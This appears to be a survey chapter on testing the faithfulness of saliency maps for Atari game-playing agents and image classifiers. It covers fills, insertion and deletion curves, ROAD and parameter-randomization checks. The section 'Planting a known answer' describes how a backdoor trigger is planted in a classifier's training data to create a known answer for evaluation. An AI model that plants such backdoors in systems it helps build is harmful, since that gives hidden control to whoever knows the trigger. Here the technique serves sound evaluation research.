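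Training an agent this way would take much more computing time than training a classifier. A classifier's images are fixed, but an agent's frames depend on its moves, so we would have to compute new maps throughout training. At three seconds per map, the time limit in the Atari benchmark, computing maps for a million frames with one method at one level of deletion would take about 35 days.

The retrained agent might also learn another way to play. If we hid the ball in Pong, the retrained agent might recover its score by following the opponent's paddle, even though the original agent had followed the ball. The retrained agent would also reach states that the original never visited, where the original's maps may mean little.

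A version that needs less compute would record the original agent's frames and moves and train a network to predict the moves from masked frames. This would keep the data fixed, but it would show whether the remaining pixels predict the move, not whether the agent uses them.

### Fills that hide the mask

Retraining also creates a problem, because the masked area itself can reveal the answer. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give the example of a classifier that must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so the test removes it. The retrained network can then infer the side from the position of the masked area, so its accuracy stays high and the map gets a bad score. A network that predicts an agent's moves could use the same cue if the maps for "left" and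 "right" tend to mark different places.

Rong and colleagues describe the leak in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. With C as the correct class, M as the mask and x′ as the masked image,

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the visible pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the information leaked by the shape of the mask. The third offsets this leak, but if the network can recognize the mask in the image, for example because the fill color occurs nowhere else, the third term is zero and the leak counts in full.

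Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the mask hard to recognize by filling each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors plus a little noise. They found that with this fill they could skip retraining the model without changing the results much, which cut computation by up to 99%.

ROAD is much more practical for agents because it leaves the agent unchanged and needs no new data, but its fill, which averages neighboring pixels, is less suitable. The fill cleanly removes a ball on a black background, but it restores a brick in the middle of a wall because the neighbors are also bricks. An insertion curve also starts with the whole frame hidden, so the fill has no visible neighbors to average. ROAD's fill would therefore be most useful early in a deletion curve.

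### When the test repeats the method

A test can resemble a saliency method so closely that the method can't fail. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* examined a measure that hides one pixel at a time and correlates each pixel's saliency score with the drop in the output. Occlusion Sensitivity with one-pixel patches calculates its scores from the same drops. If both filled in hidden pixels the same way, the correlation would be perfect for any network, trained or not, but it wouldn't measure how pixels work together.

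Insertion and deletion curves are less circular because they hide many pixels at once, but they still favor methods that use the same fill as the test, as the reversals between black and gray patches in the Atari benchmark show. This is reasonable if the question is about a particular fill, but harder to defend when the claim is that one method is generally more faithful than another. A fairer design would hold out one fill for testing, for example by tuning the methods on black and noise and testing them on a blur. Huber and colleagues used the same two fills for tuning and for the final test. Gradient methods use no fill, so they are at a disadvantage against perturbation methods whose fill matches the test's.

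### How much the details matter

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* tested how consistent these scores are, using reliability measures from psychological testing. The researchers trained one network to sort small photographs into ten classes, then scored four saliency methods and an edge detector on 10,000 test images. They replaced masked pixels with the average color in one version of the test and with random colors in the other.

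They treated each image as an examiner who ranks the methods and calculated the agreement between examiners with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, which came from replacing the 100 highest-scored pixels with the average color. Replacing them with random colors gave 0.22. Leaving out the edge detector, which consistently ranked low in this test, reduced the two values to 0.37 and 0.13.

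A low α means that the average ranking is a poor guide to which map to trust for a particular image. The average ranking can still be right, and with 10,000 images the averages were very precise. A high α would not show that the test is valid. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) notes that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient.

The order of deletion mattered even more than the fill. The researchers also deleted the lowest-scored pixels first, in which case a good map should keep the output high. This reversed the ranking of the methods, and the edge detector, which ignores the network, was now among the best. It gives low scores to large areas of flat color, and painting those areas with the average color removes little. Atari frames contain even more flat color than photographs, so an edge detector might do very well on a similar test of Atari agents.

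The scores from the two orders were also positively correlated across images, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.77 for the four methods. A good map should produce a large drop in one test and a small drop in the other, so the correlation should be negative. The positive correlations suggest that both scores partly measure how sensitive the network is to any damage to an image. The researchers stress that they tested a single network and that their results show only that such scores can be unreliable.

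A method's lead in the Atari benchmark can also be uncertain. For the Q-value with black fill in Pac-Man, Occlusion Sensitivity scores 3.08 (standard deviation 3.2) and the best version of LIME scores 2.83 (standard deviation 5.3). If the 1,000 frames were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.2 (ignoring that both methods were tested on the same frames), nearly as large as the difference of 0.25. The frames come from one stream of play, so many are probably similar, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

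Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found similar problems with a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. The transformer divides an image into patches and calculates attention weights, which set how much each patch draws on the others. The study compared three fixed fills with attention masking, which leaves the hidden patches out of this calculation. The table shows deletion scores for a random order and three of the study's methods, where lower is better.

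| Fill | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | GradCAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| Darkest value in the image | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Poolpol and colleagues emphasize that the ranking of methods depends on the fill. The evidence for this is weak for the two best methods, which swap places but have overlapping confidence intervals. The fill has a much clearer effect on the gap between the methods and the random order. This gap is large with attention masking and almost disappears with black fill.

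Their "black" was far darker than anything in the scans. A network that gave every scan the same answer would average 0.333 over the three classes, so black patches seem to have ruined the prediction almost immediately, wherever they were. In Atari, noise is the less familiar fill, and it is also the one with which most methods did worse than a random map. Unfamiliar frames may partly explain this, but they can't fully explain it, since gray patches did well on the same noisy frames.

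For agents built on transformers, attention masking would remove the need to choose a fill value for the masked region. A DQN has no direct equivalent, because its convolutional layers need a number at every position.

The MRI study also found that a map needs to explain the output that the test measures. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged GradCAM's maps over all three classes, its deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order. Noise Sensitivity similarly combines the changes in all the agent's actions, so a test that measures only the chosen action may underrate it.

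### Maps made to score well

VisionMask was trained on an objective similar to the tests used to evaluate its maps. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) goes further and presents a theorem about maps that are optimal on ten measures at once, including insertion and deletion.

The theorem concerns a map that predicts the effect of hiding features at least as well as any other map. For any collection of feature sets, no other map gives a higher correlation between each set's total score and how much the output changes when we hide that set. The theorem states that this map is optimal on all ten measures. The key step in the proof is that if set A's total score is at least as high as set B's, hiding A must change the output at least as much as hiding B.

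The theorem assumes that such a map exists, but for some networks no map can satisfy the key step. The Breakout agent described earlier outputs 0.5 when it sees only the ball, 0.1 when it sees only the paddle or only the bricks, 0.9 when it sees the paddle and bricks, and 0.6 when it sees any other pair. Suppose it outputs 1 when it sees the full frame.

- Hiding the ball lowers the output by 0.1 and hiding the paddle lowers it by 0.4, so the paddle needs the higher score.
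- Hiding the ball and bricks lowers it by 0.9 and hiding the paddle and bricks lowers it by 0.5, so the ball needs the higher score.

The theorem also holds the fill and the measure of change fixed, so it doesn't settle which fill to use.

Guo and colleagues can't calculate the optimal map, so they train a network to approximate it. They generate maps with existing methods, discard those that score poorly on any of the ten measures, and train the network both to imitate the rest and to raise the correlation. DeepFaith had the best average rank, sometimes tied, on all 12 tasks with images, text and tables. Guo and colleagues used the same ten measures to select the training maps and to judge the results, so these ranks need the same caution as VisionMask's scores.

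The imitation goal also seems to matter more than the correlation goal. On one set of medical images, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.356 with both training goals, 0.463 with imitation alone and 0.830 with correlation alone. Guo and colleagues did not test agents.

A saliency map's score can improve misleadingly even when the test involves no retraining. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred finished maps without using the network or the images. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score, which involves retraining, in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score, which doesn't, in 78.

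The likely reason is that blurry maps remove connected areas. On a collection of bird photographs, retrained networks classified 71% of the images correctly after losing a random half of the pixels, but only 28% after losing a random rectangle of the same size, even though neither choice of pixels depends on the network. Song and colleagues also construct a case in which processing a map removes all its information about the network but still improves the map's ROAR score.

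Part of RISE's lead over random maps in the Atari benchmark may come from smoothness alone, because the random maps consisted of unrelated pixels.

### Planting a known answer

Another approach is to build a network for which we know what the map should show. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) do this by planting a backdoor in an image classifier. They add a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and relabel those images as a target class. The trained network then assigns almost any image with the trigger to that class.

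One test of saliency maps uses a network with a planted backdoor. It takes an image with the backdoor's trigger and replaces the highest-scored pixels with the same pixels from the clean original. If the map is right, this removes the trigger and the network returns to the correct label. The test also measures how much of the trigger the map highlighted. It doesn't require retraining the network after the backdoor is planted, and it needs no artificial fill because the replacement pixels come from the real image.

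Testing maps against a known trigger has limits. If the network responds to only one corner of the trigger, a faithful map will mark only that corner. A method that finds a compact trigger may still fail on a strategy that depends on many objects. Yang and colleagues left out perturbation methods such as LIME and occlusion, partly because they require a lot of computation, so their results don't show how the methods in the Atari benchmark would do.

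Huber and colleagues give two reasons for doubting that planted answers would work for agents. Reinforcement learning has no ready-made dataset to alter, and it isn't clear how an agent's long-term decisions should respond to an artificial feature.

The first obstacle seems manageable, because we can alter the game instead. For example, we could show a symbol in the corner at random times and reward the agent only for firing while it is visible. The second is more serious, because the agent must still watch the ghosts to survive, and its Q-values will include the rewards it expects from later symbols. We would know that a map of the agent's choice to fire should mark the symbol, but not what else it should mark, and we would know even less about the right map for the Q-value.

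### What a careful tester can do

No fill is neutral, so it makes sense to test with several, including at least one that wasn't used by any of the methods or in tuning. If a method scores best with every fill, its lead can't be due to a quirk of one fill. It also helps to report the agent's output for the fully masked frame, because a high Q-value there may mean the agent is treating the mask as a favorable game state.

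Saliency maps should be compared with more than random pixels. A blurred random map shows how much of a score comes from smoothness, and an edge detector shows how much comes from marking any visible object. The edge detector is probably harder to beat in Atari games, where most of what stands out from the background is part of the game.

Both the insertion and deletion curves are also worth running, since a map can do well on one and badly on the other, as SARFA's did in Ms. Pac-Man. Poolpol and colleagues also report the first 30% of each curve separately, which for deletion covers the frames closest to real ones. Averages should come with their spread and with the share of frames on which one method beats another. These figures should be calculated over several separate games, so that similar frames aren't counted as independent tests.

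## How does the parameter-randomization test work, and which methods pass it?

The parameter-randomization test replaces a network's learned weights with random ones and checks whether the saliency map changes. If it doesn't, the map can't be showing what the network learned. Most perturbation methods pass this test on Atari agents. The exception is Noise Sensitivity, whose maps barely change when the output layer is randomized, though scoring only the chosen action fixes this problem.

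Unlike insertion and deletion curves, the parameter-randomization test does not itself require choosing what to fill hidden pixels with. An edge detector fails the test because its map does not depend on the network's weights.

### From the output layer down

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues start with a model simple enough to check by hand, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient map is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights always changes the map. For a deep network, they use a procedure called cascading randomization:

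1. Compute the map of a frame with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random values, leave the other layers alone, and compute the map of the same frame again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, recompute the map, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

A DQN has three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, so each frame gives five comparisons. The first, with only the output layer randomized, is the most informative. The lower layers still respond to balls and ghosts as they did before, but the Q-values no longer mean anything, so a map that stays the same can't be explaining them.

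Adebayo and colleagues also randomized one layer at a time while keeping the others as trained. This version and the cascade have the same first step, but from the second step on, the cascade can't show which layer caused a change because the layers above are random too. Huber and colleagues used only the cascade on their Atari agents.

Some methods, such as VisionMask, train a separate network to draw the maps. Once trained, VisionMask uses only the frame and its own weights, so recomputing a map after randomizing the agent would give the same result. A fair test would require training a new VisionMask for every randomized agent.

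On image classifiers, plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, failed, and so did Guided GradCAM. For a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues found that the Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a completely random network.

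Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores were scrambled. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they took absolute values first, and fell to zero almost at once when they kept the signs. They explain that the input dominates the product, especially when most of the input is zero. Many Atari frames are mostly black, and a black pixel has the value 0, so its product with the gradient is 0 for any weights.

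### Three ways to compare two maps

Huber and colleagues compared maps using three measures from Adebayo and colleagues. Each measure equals 1 for identical maps and is close to 0 for unrelated ones.

**Spearman rank correlation** compares the order of the pixels. If d is the difference between a pixel's ranks in the two maps and n is the number of pixels, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

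Like the insertion curve, it ignores the size of the scores. It also ignores where the pixels are on the screen.

**Structural similarity (SSIM)** compares small windows at the same position in both maps. For windows x and y with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σₓᵧ,

SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The SSIM of two maps is the average over all windows, which were 7 × 7 pixels in the Atari tests. If both maps are zero throughout a window, only the constants remain and the window scores 1, the maximum. Two maps that are mostly blank therefore have a high SSIM even if their bright spots have nothing in common.

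**Correlation of edge histograms** compares the outlines in two maps. It divides each map into cells, here of 3 × 3 pixels, and computes a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) for each cell, which records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction. The measure is the Pearson correlation between the two maps' histograms.

### Opposite signs and random maps

Randomizing weights can reverse a saliency map, making every bright area dark. For example, if hiding the ball lowered the Q-value before, it may raise it once the output weights are random. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, saw such reversals in some relevance-propagation maps after randomizing a classifier's last layer. A rank correlation of −1 between the original and randomized maps would look like a complete change, although both mark exactly the same places with opposite signs.

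Huber and colleagues follow their remedy. They compare the new map S′ with the original map S both as it is and multiplied by −1, and keep the larger value:

similarity = max( sim(S, S′), sim(−S, S′) )

This makes the test stricter, since a method can no longer pass just by reversing the sign.

We also need to know how similar two unrelated maps look. Huber and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random maps and averaged the similarities for each type of noise:

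| Random maps | Rank correlation | SSIM | Edge histograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0.0087 | 0.0136 | 0.0096 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0093 | 0.0374 | 0.0087 |

All the values are close to zero, as they should be. The small positive rank correlations are probably due to the sign rule. For two unrelated maps of 7,056 independent pixels, the rank correlation has a standard deviation of about 1/84, or 0.012. Keeping the larger of ρ and −ρ then gives an average of about 0.0095, close to both values in the table.

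Real saliency maps are smoother than pixel noise, so they are more likely to look alike by chance. The RISE maps in the benchmark come from masks with 8 × 8 cells. If such a map behaves like 64 independent values, two unrelated maps would have an average similarity of about 0.10 under the same rule. A rank correlation of 0.1 would then be about what chance produces for RISE, though it would be far above chance for two maps of pixel noise. Adebayo and colleagues also compared real maps with random ones, but neither calibration compares two unrelated smooth maps.

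### Why the shuffled-label test doesn't carry over

Adebayo and colleagues propose a companion test that randomizes the training data by shuffling the image labels. They train a network on the shuffled labels until it has memorized more than 95% of them, then compare its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The network trained on shuffled labels learns nothing general about which images belong to which class. Gradient maps changed substantially in this test, while the Guided Backpropagation map of a handwritten 0 still marked most of the digit.

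Huber and colleagues ran only the parameter-randomization test. The data-randomization test requires shuffling the training labels, and a DQN has no labels because it learns from rewards.

Shuffling the rewards instead would not force the agent to memorize anything. If the game gave a random reward at each step, regardless of the frame and the action, the rewards would average out and no action would be better than another. A classifier with shuffled labels, by contrast, still has a definite answer to learn for each image.

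Another option is to record an agent's frames and moves, shuffle the moves and train a network to reproduce them. But this would test maps of an imitator, which predicts moves and has no Q-values. The closest workable version may be to train a second agent on the same game with a different reward, such as one for losing lives quickly, and compare both agents' maps on the same frames. But the second agent would rarely have seen the frames that a good player reaches, so its maps might differ for that reason alone.

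### Results on four Atari games

Huber and colleagues ran the cascade on 1,000 frames from each of their four games. They believed they were the first to compare different perturbation methods with this test for any kind of model, although *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* applies it to one perturbation method in its appendix.

A perturbation method may seem certain to pass this test. It gets its scores by running the network, so changing the network should change the scores. Sixt and colleagues left these methods out of their study because treating the model as a black box avoids the fault they had found in relevance propagation.

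This expectation held for most of the methods. Occlusion Sensitivity, RISE and SARFA depended on the learned weights about as much as the best gradient and relevance-propagation methods did in earlier studies of classifiers. Huber and colleagues plot the similarities as curves without listing the values, so this result is based on which curves drop and which stay high.

LIME passed on rank correlation and SSIM, but its edge histograms were very highly correlated. This is probably an artifact of its superpixels, which depend on the frame and not on the agent, so their borders stay in the same places for any weights. Suppose a frame has four superpixels of equal size with scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and randomizing the output layer changes these to 2, 4, 1 and 3. The rank correlation is exactly 0, but there is still a sharp edge at every border, so the edge histograms remain similar. Huber and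 colleagues give the same explanation and don't count the result as evidence that LIME ignores the weights.

The article's confidence intervals are so narrow they are barely visible, but they reflect the number of frames, and the article doesn't mention repeating the test with new random weights. One random draw of the output weights might resemble the trained weights more than another, and testing more frames wouldn't reveal this.

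The results may also not hold for agents other than DQNs. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) found that the amount of change in a map varied between detectors, and recommends running the test for every combination of model and method. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that SSIM can't separate the effect of random weights from noise in the maps, so we shouldn't rank the methods that passed by how low their similarities were.

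### The fault in Noise Sensitivity

Noise Sensitivity was the real exception, because its maps stayed similar to the originals when the output layer was randomized. Occlusion Sensitivity's maps changed a great deal, even though the two methods are similar and differ mainly in what they use to hide a region and what their scores measure.

To find out which difference was responsible, Huber and colleagues changed one at a time:

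| Version | What hides the region | What the score measures | Dependence on the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise Sensitivity | Blur | Squared changes, all actions | Low |
| Noise Sensitivity Black | Black circle | Squared changes, all actions | Low |
| Noise Sensitivity Chosen Action | Blur | Signed drop, chosen action | Much higher |
| Occlusion Sensitivity | Black square | Signed drop, chosen action | High |

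Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference, so the blur did not cause the fault. Changing the score fixed it. The two changes were not tested together because the result would be Occlusion Sensitivity with circles instead of squares.

They attribute this to the original score taking all actions into account, so that it measures a general increase in entropy, or disorder, among the outputs. A score for one action captures a more specific change. When Puri and colleagues introduced SARFA, they objected to adding up changes over all actions, and Huber and colleagues present their result as the first computational evidence for that objection.

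However, the successful modification dropped the other actions and also stopped squaring the change, which restored its sign. We can't tell from the experiment which of the two mattered.

### Why a random output layer can leave the map intact

The following explanation is our own and does not come from Huber and colleagues. The output layer of a DQN is linear:

q = Wh + b

Here h is the list of activations in the last hidden layer, W is the matrix of output weights with one row per action, and b is a list of constants. Altering a patch of the screen changes h by Δh and the Q-values by WΔh, since b cancels. The patch's Noise Sensitivity score is therefore ½‖WΔh‖².

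Randomizing the output layer replaces W but leaves every Δh exactly as it was. Suppose the new W has m rows, and its entries are independent with mean 0 and variance σ². The Q-value of action i then changes by Σⱼ WᵢⱼΔhⱼ. If we square this sum and average over all possible random weights, the products of different entries average to 0 and only the squares remain, which gives σ²‖Δh‖². Adding up the m actions gives

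E‖WΔh‖² = mσ² ‖Δh‖²

The factor mσ² is the same for every patch, so normalizing the map removes it. On average, Noise Sensitivity with a random output layer therefore still shows how much each patch disturbs the last hidden layer, which depends entirely on the learned weights below the output layer.

The new map therefore resembles the original only if patches that change the hidden layer a lot also change the trained Q-values a lot. With a trained W, a large change in h could still leave the Q-values nearly unchanged. This is probably rare, because training adjusts the hidden layer to produce what the output layer uses.

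The formula describes an average, and a single random W will deviate from it. If W's entries are normally distributed, the standard deviation of ‖WΔh‖² is √(2/m) times its mean, or 71% of the mean for Breakout's 4 actions and 33% for Frostbite's 18. If the explanation is right, the fault should tend to be more pronounced in games with more actions.

A signed score for one action behaves differently. If w is that action's row of W, the drop in its Q-value is −w · Δh, which averages to 0 over random weights for every patch, however large Δh is. The map's pattern would still survive randomization if all patches changed the hidden layer in the same direction and differed only in strength. A random w would then multiply all the scores by the same number. Apart from scale, the map would be unchanged or have its signs reversed, and the sign rule would count both as a perfect match. The large drop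 in similarity that Huber and colleagues found suggests that different patches change the hidden layer in different directions.

As a small example of both effects, suppose a Pac-Man agent has two hidden units and two actions. The trained rows of W are (−1, −1) for the chosen action and (−1, 0) for the other, and the random rows are (1, −2) and (2, 1).

| Hidden object | Δh | Noise score, trained | Noise score, random | Drop for chosen action, trained | Drop for chosen action, random |
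|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | (4, 0) | 16 | 40 | 4 | −4 |
| Power pellet | (0, 3) | 4.5 | 22.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Pellet | (1, 1) | 2.5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Empty corridor | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Noise Sensitivity scores keep their order, so their rank correlation is 1 even though the output weights are now meaningless. The correlation for the signed drop is −0.2, which the sign rule turns into 0.2.

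If we square the drop for the chosen action, the random scores become 16, 36, 1 and 0, and their rank correlation with the trained drops is 0.8. This restores most of the resemblance without using the other action, so squaring seems to matter more than the number of actions. Adding up signed changes over all actions should remove the resemblance, because it is equivalent to using a single random row, the sum of the rows for all the actions.

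SARFA's result fits this account better than it fits the objection to using all actions. SARFA passed even though its score depends on every Q-value through the softmax, and it keeps the sign of the loss of share. The results for classifiers also support this account, since the methods that multiply gradient by input passed when the researchers kept the signs but not when they took absolute values. A direct test would run two more versions of Noise Sensitivity. If this account is right, the version that uses the squared change for the chosen action should largely fail, and the version that uses the signed sum over all actions should pass.

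Empty screen space could make the fault worse. Blurring a uniformly black area changes nothing, so its Noise Sensitivity score is 0 for any weights. If 80% of a frame is empty and all the objects score above 0, two maps have a rank correlation of about 0.98 even when they rank the objects in unrelated orders. A signed score avoids this because random weights put some objects above the background and others below it. But emptiness can't be the main cause. It would keep the similarity high in every layer, and Huber and colleagues single out the output layer.

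A drawback of the repaired version is that, like Occlusion Sensitivity, it scores a threatening ghost below an empty corridor. Taking absolute values would highlight the ghost again, but it would also discard the sign and probably restore much of the fault. Huber and colleagues published no insertion scores for the repaired version, so we don't know whether it also finds the important pixels better.

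### An earlier check of relevance propagation

A year earlier, a different kind of map had failed at the same end of the network. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) introduced a selective form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to show people which parts of a Pac-Man screen a DQN used. In the fully connected layers, it uses the z⁺-rule, which divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons below in proportion to their positive contributions. Between convolutional layers, it passes all of a neuron's relevance to the largest contributor. It uses the z⁺-rule again for the last step to the pixels.

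They ran the cascade on 1,000 steps of play. The maps depended on the learned weights, but they did not sufficiently reflect the two fully connected layers. SSIM was fairly high throughout, which they attribute to the many zeros all the maps shared.

Sixt and colleagues explain why the z⁺-rule has this weakness. Each layer passes relevance down in fixed positive shares, so going through several layers averages it repeatedly. For example, suppose each layer has two neurons and passes 70% of a neuron's relevance straight down and 30% to the neighbor. If all the relevance starts at the left neuron, the left neuron has 70% after one layer, 58% after two and 51% after four. If it all starts at the right neuron, the left neuron has 49% after four layers, so the starting point hardly matters by then. The product of the layers' matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns any starting vector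 into a multiple of the same map.

The output layer sets where the relevance starts, so its influence fades as the relevance passes back toward the input. Sixt and colleagues used this rule on the VGG-16 classifier to explain the labels "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same picture, and the two maps were nearly identical. Most of the methods they tested that replace the gradient with a modified rule had the same weakness. The exception was DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance affect each other.

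For an agent, the equivalent problem would be a map for "left" that looks almost like the map for "right". Huber, Weitz and colleagues accept that their maps don't distinguish well between actions, and note that maps that do are often noisy or leave out some layers. Their method may still show what the agent detects on the screen, but it doesn't explain well why the agent chose one direction over another.

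These results don't apply to every form of LRP. A version that keeps both positive and negative contributions is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input in many common networks, and it does not converge to a single map. An LRP study of an agent is therefore hard to judge unless we know which rule it used in each layer.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* applies a related check to its LRP maps. Beylier and colleagues recomputed the maps for the same 50 frames at many points during training, so any change in the relevance assigned to the ball or the bricks had to come from the weights. An edge detector would have shown no change. But training changes all the layers together, so this check can't show whether a map depends on the output layer.

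## What does passing or failing the randomization test show?

Passing the test shows only that a map depends in some way on the network's weights. Failing is harder to interpret, because even a faithful map may change little when the upper layers are randomized, especially on a mostly black screen. But if a map stays almost identical, that is strong evidence that it can't explain why the agent chose one action over another.

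None of the critics discussed here tested game-playing agents, so what follows about Atari is inference unless it comes from Huber and colleagues.

### Necessary but not sufficient

A saliency method can't be faithful if its maps don't depend on the agent's weights. Suppose one Pong agent follows the ball and another follows the opponent's paddle. Such a method would mark the same pixels for both agents on the same frame, so it would be wrong about at least one of them.

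A map can depend on the weights without being faithful. Suppose we add up all the weights of a network, use the total to seed a random-number generator, and fill the map with the numbers it produces. The same network always gets the same map, and randomizing the output layer changes every pixel, but the map contains no information about which pixels the agent uses. This method would probably still pass the test, and more convincingly than any real one, because pairs of uniform noise maps had average similarities of about 0.01 on all three measures in the calibration by Huber and colleagues.

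If a faithful method passes the randomization test, the same method with its pixel ranking reversed would also pass, because reversing both maps leaves the rank correlation between the trained and randomized maps unchanged. The test compares a method's maps only with each other, not with the agent's response to the pixels, so it can't detect the reversal. An insertion curve would probably reveal the reversal.

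In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues wrote that invariance can rule out a method for certain tasks, and offered their tests as guidance "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

### Two tests, opposite rankings

Other researchers have ranked methods by how much the map changes, treating a larger change as a sign of a better method. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues compared this ranking with one based on hiding parts of the image, using three image classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

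For the randomization test, they reset the layers from the output downward and measured the structural similarity (SSIM) of the maps. For the other test, they took the 30 regions with the highest average scores, replaced them one after another with patches from a blurred copy, and recorded how far the classifier's score fell.

The randomization test and the blurring test gave contradictory results. Guided Backpropagation did worse on the randomization test than plain gradients, gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. But when regions were blurred, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) clearly did better than those three.

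This doesn't prove that the randomization test is at fault. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that blurring produces partly implausible images and that altering the images another way would give different scores. Blurring also removes edges, and Guided Backpropagation maps often look like the output of an edge detector, so the method may score well for reasons that have little to do with the network. Running an edge detector through both tests would help settle this. Some of the researchers also helped develop LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome. But their two explanations for the gap rest on mathematical arguments that don't depend on the blurring results.

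### Noise makes a map look sensitive

The first explanation is that the similarity measures reward noise. In the SSIM formula, the factor that compares the means is never larger than 1 in absolute value. If the maps x and y are unrelated within a window, their covariance is 0 and their SSIM there is at most

c₂ / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)

which is close to 0 when the variances are much larger than the small constant c₂. Binder and colleagues prove that, for fixed means and variances, no pair of maps with a covariance of 0 or more has a lower expected SSIM in absolute value. Pure noise therefore gets the best possible score among such maps. They prove similar results for rank correlation and for the squared difference between normalized maps, so switching to either of those doesn't solve the problem.

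Noise can make the test easier to pass even when a map isn't pure noise. Suppose the patterns in the trained and randomized maps have a correlation of 0.8, and the method adds independent noise to each map. The correlation falls to 0.4 if the noise has the same variance as the pattern, and to 0.2 if it has three times the variance. The noisier method appears to depend more on the weights, although the underlying patterns are the same.

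Gradients in deep networks vary erratically and can resemble noise, which may explain why gradient methods do so well on this test. The published conference version adds a warning that tuning a method on the randomization test could select noisier maps. Huber and colleagues avoided this risk by tuning only on insertion scores.

The gradient problem is probably less severe for a DQN, which has only five layers, and the Atari benchmark didn't test gradient methods. Random sampling is a more likely source of noise in the benchmark's maps. Occlusion Sensitivity, Noise Sensitivity and SARFA always give the same map for the same frame and weights, but RISE and LIME use random masks. If they draw new masks after the weights change, some of the drop in similarity between the old and new maps comes from the masks.

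A simple control would be to rerun RISE on the trained agent with new masks. If two maps of the same agent have a correlation of only 0.6, a correlation of 0.5 after randomization is weak evidence that the maps depend on the weights. The random maps that Huber and colleagues used for calibration show how low the similarity between unrelated maps can be, but not how high it can be between two RISE maps of the same agent.

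### What random upper layers leave intact

The second explanation concerns the network itself. When only the upper layers are random, we can write its output as

f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ is the part that keeps its learned weights and g is the random part. If changing a pixel has no effect on φ, it has no effect on f either, whatever weights g has. A faithful map should then give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues conclude that a faithful map can change only to a limited extent, and that beyond this point only a less faithful map, such as a noisier one, would do better on the test.

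They illustrate this with the classifier VGG-16. They kept the layers up to the twelfth, randomized the rest with five seeds, and drew LRP maps for three photographs. The outlines of a fish, a golf ball and a flagstick remained visible after randomization, and the maps still marked a lake and some grass as irrelevant. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes a similar pattern for another method, where object structure disappears before simple edges because the lower layers are randomized last.

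Large activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives a group of large activations and a group of small ones, and each large activation is at least K times as big as any small one. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group's contribution is at least as big is no more than

½ − (1/π) · arctan(K/γ)

where γ is the square root of the number of small activations divided by the number of large ones. For K = 10 and groups of equal size, the probability is at most 3.2%. With 100 small activations for every large one, the limit rises to 25%. Using the activations of three trained classifiers, Binder and colleagues estimate that these probabilities are small in practice. A region that strongly activates the last trained layer will therefore usually contribute a lot to the output of a random layer above it.

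Both effects should be strong on Atari frames. Occlusion Sensitivity's black patches have no effect on black background, whatever the weights. In the first convolutional layer, each filter produces the same activation, set by its bias, wherever its input is all black, and balls, ghosts and bricks make the activations vary. Faithful maps of a trained agent and a partly randomized one can therefore match over most of the screen.

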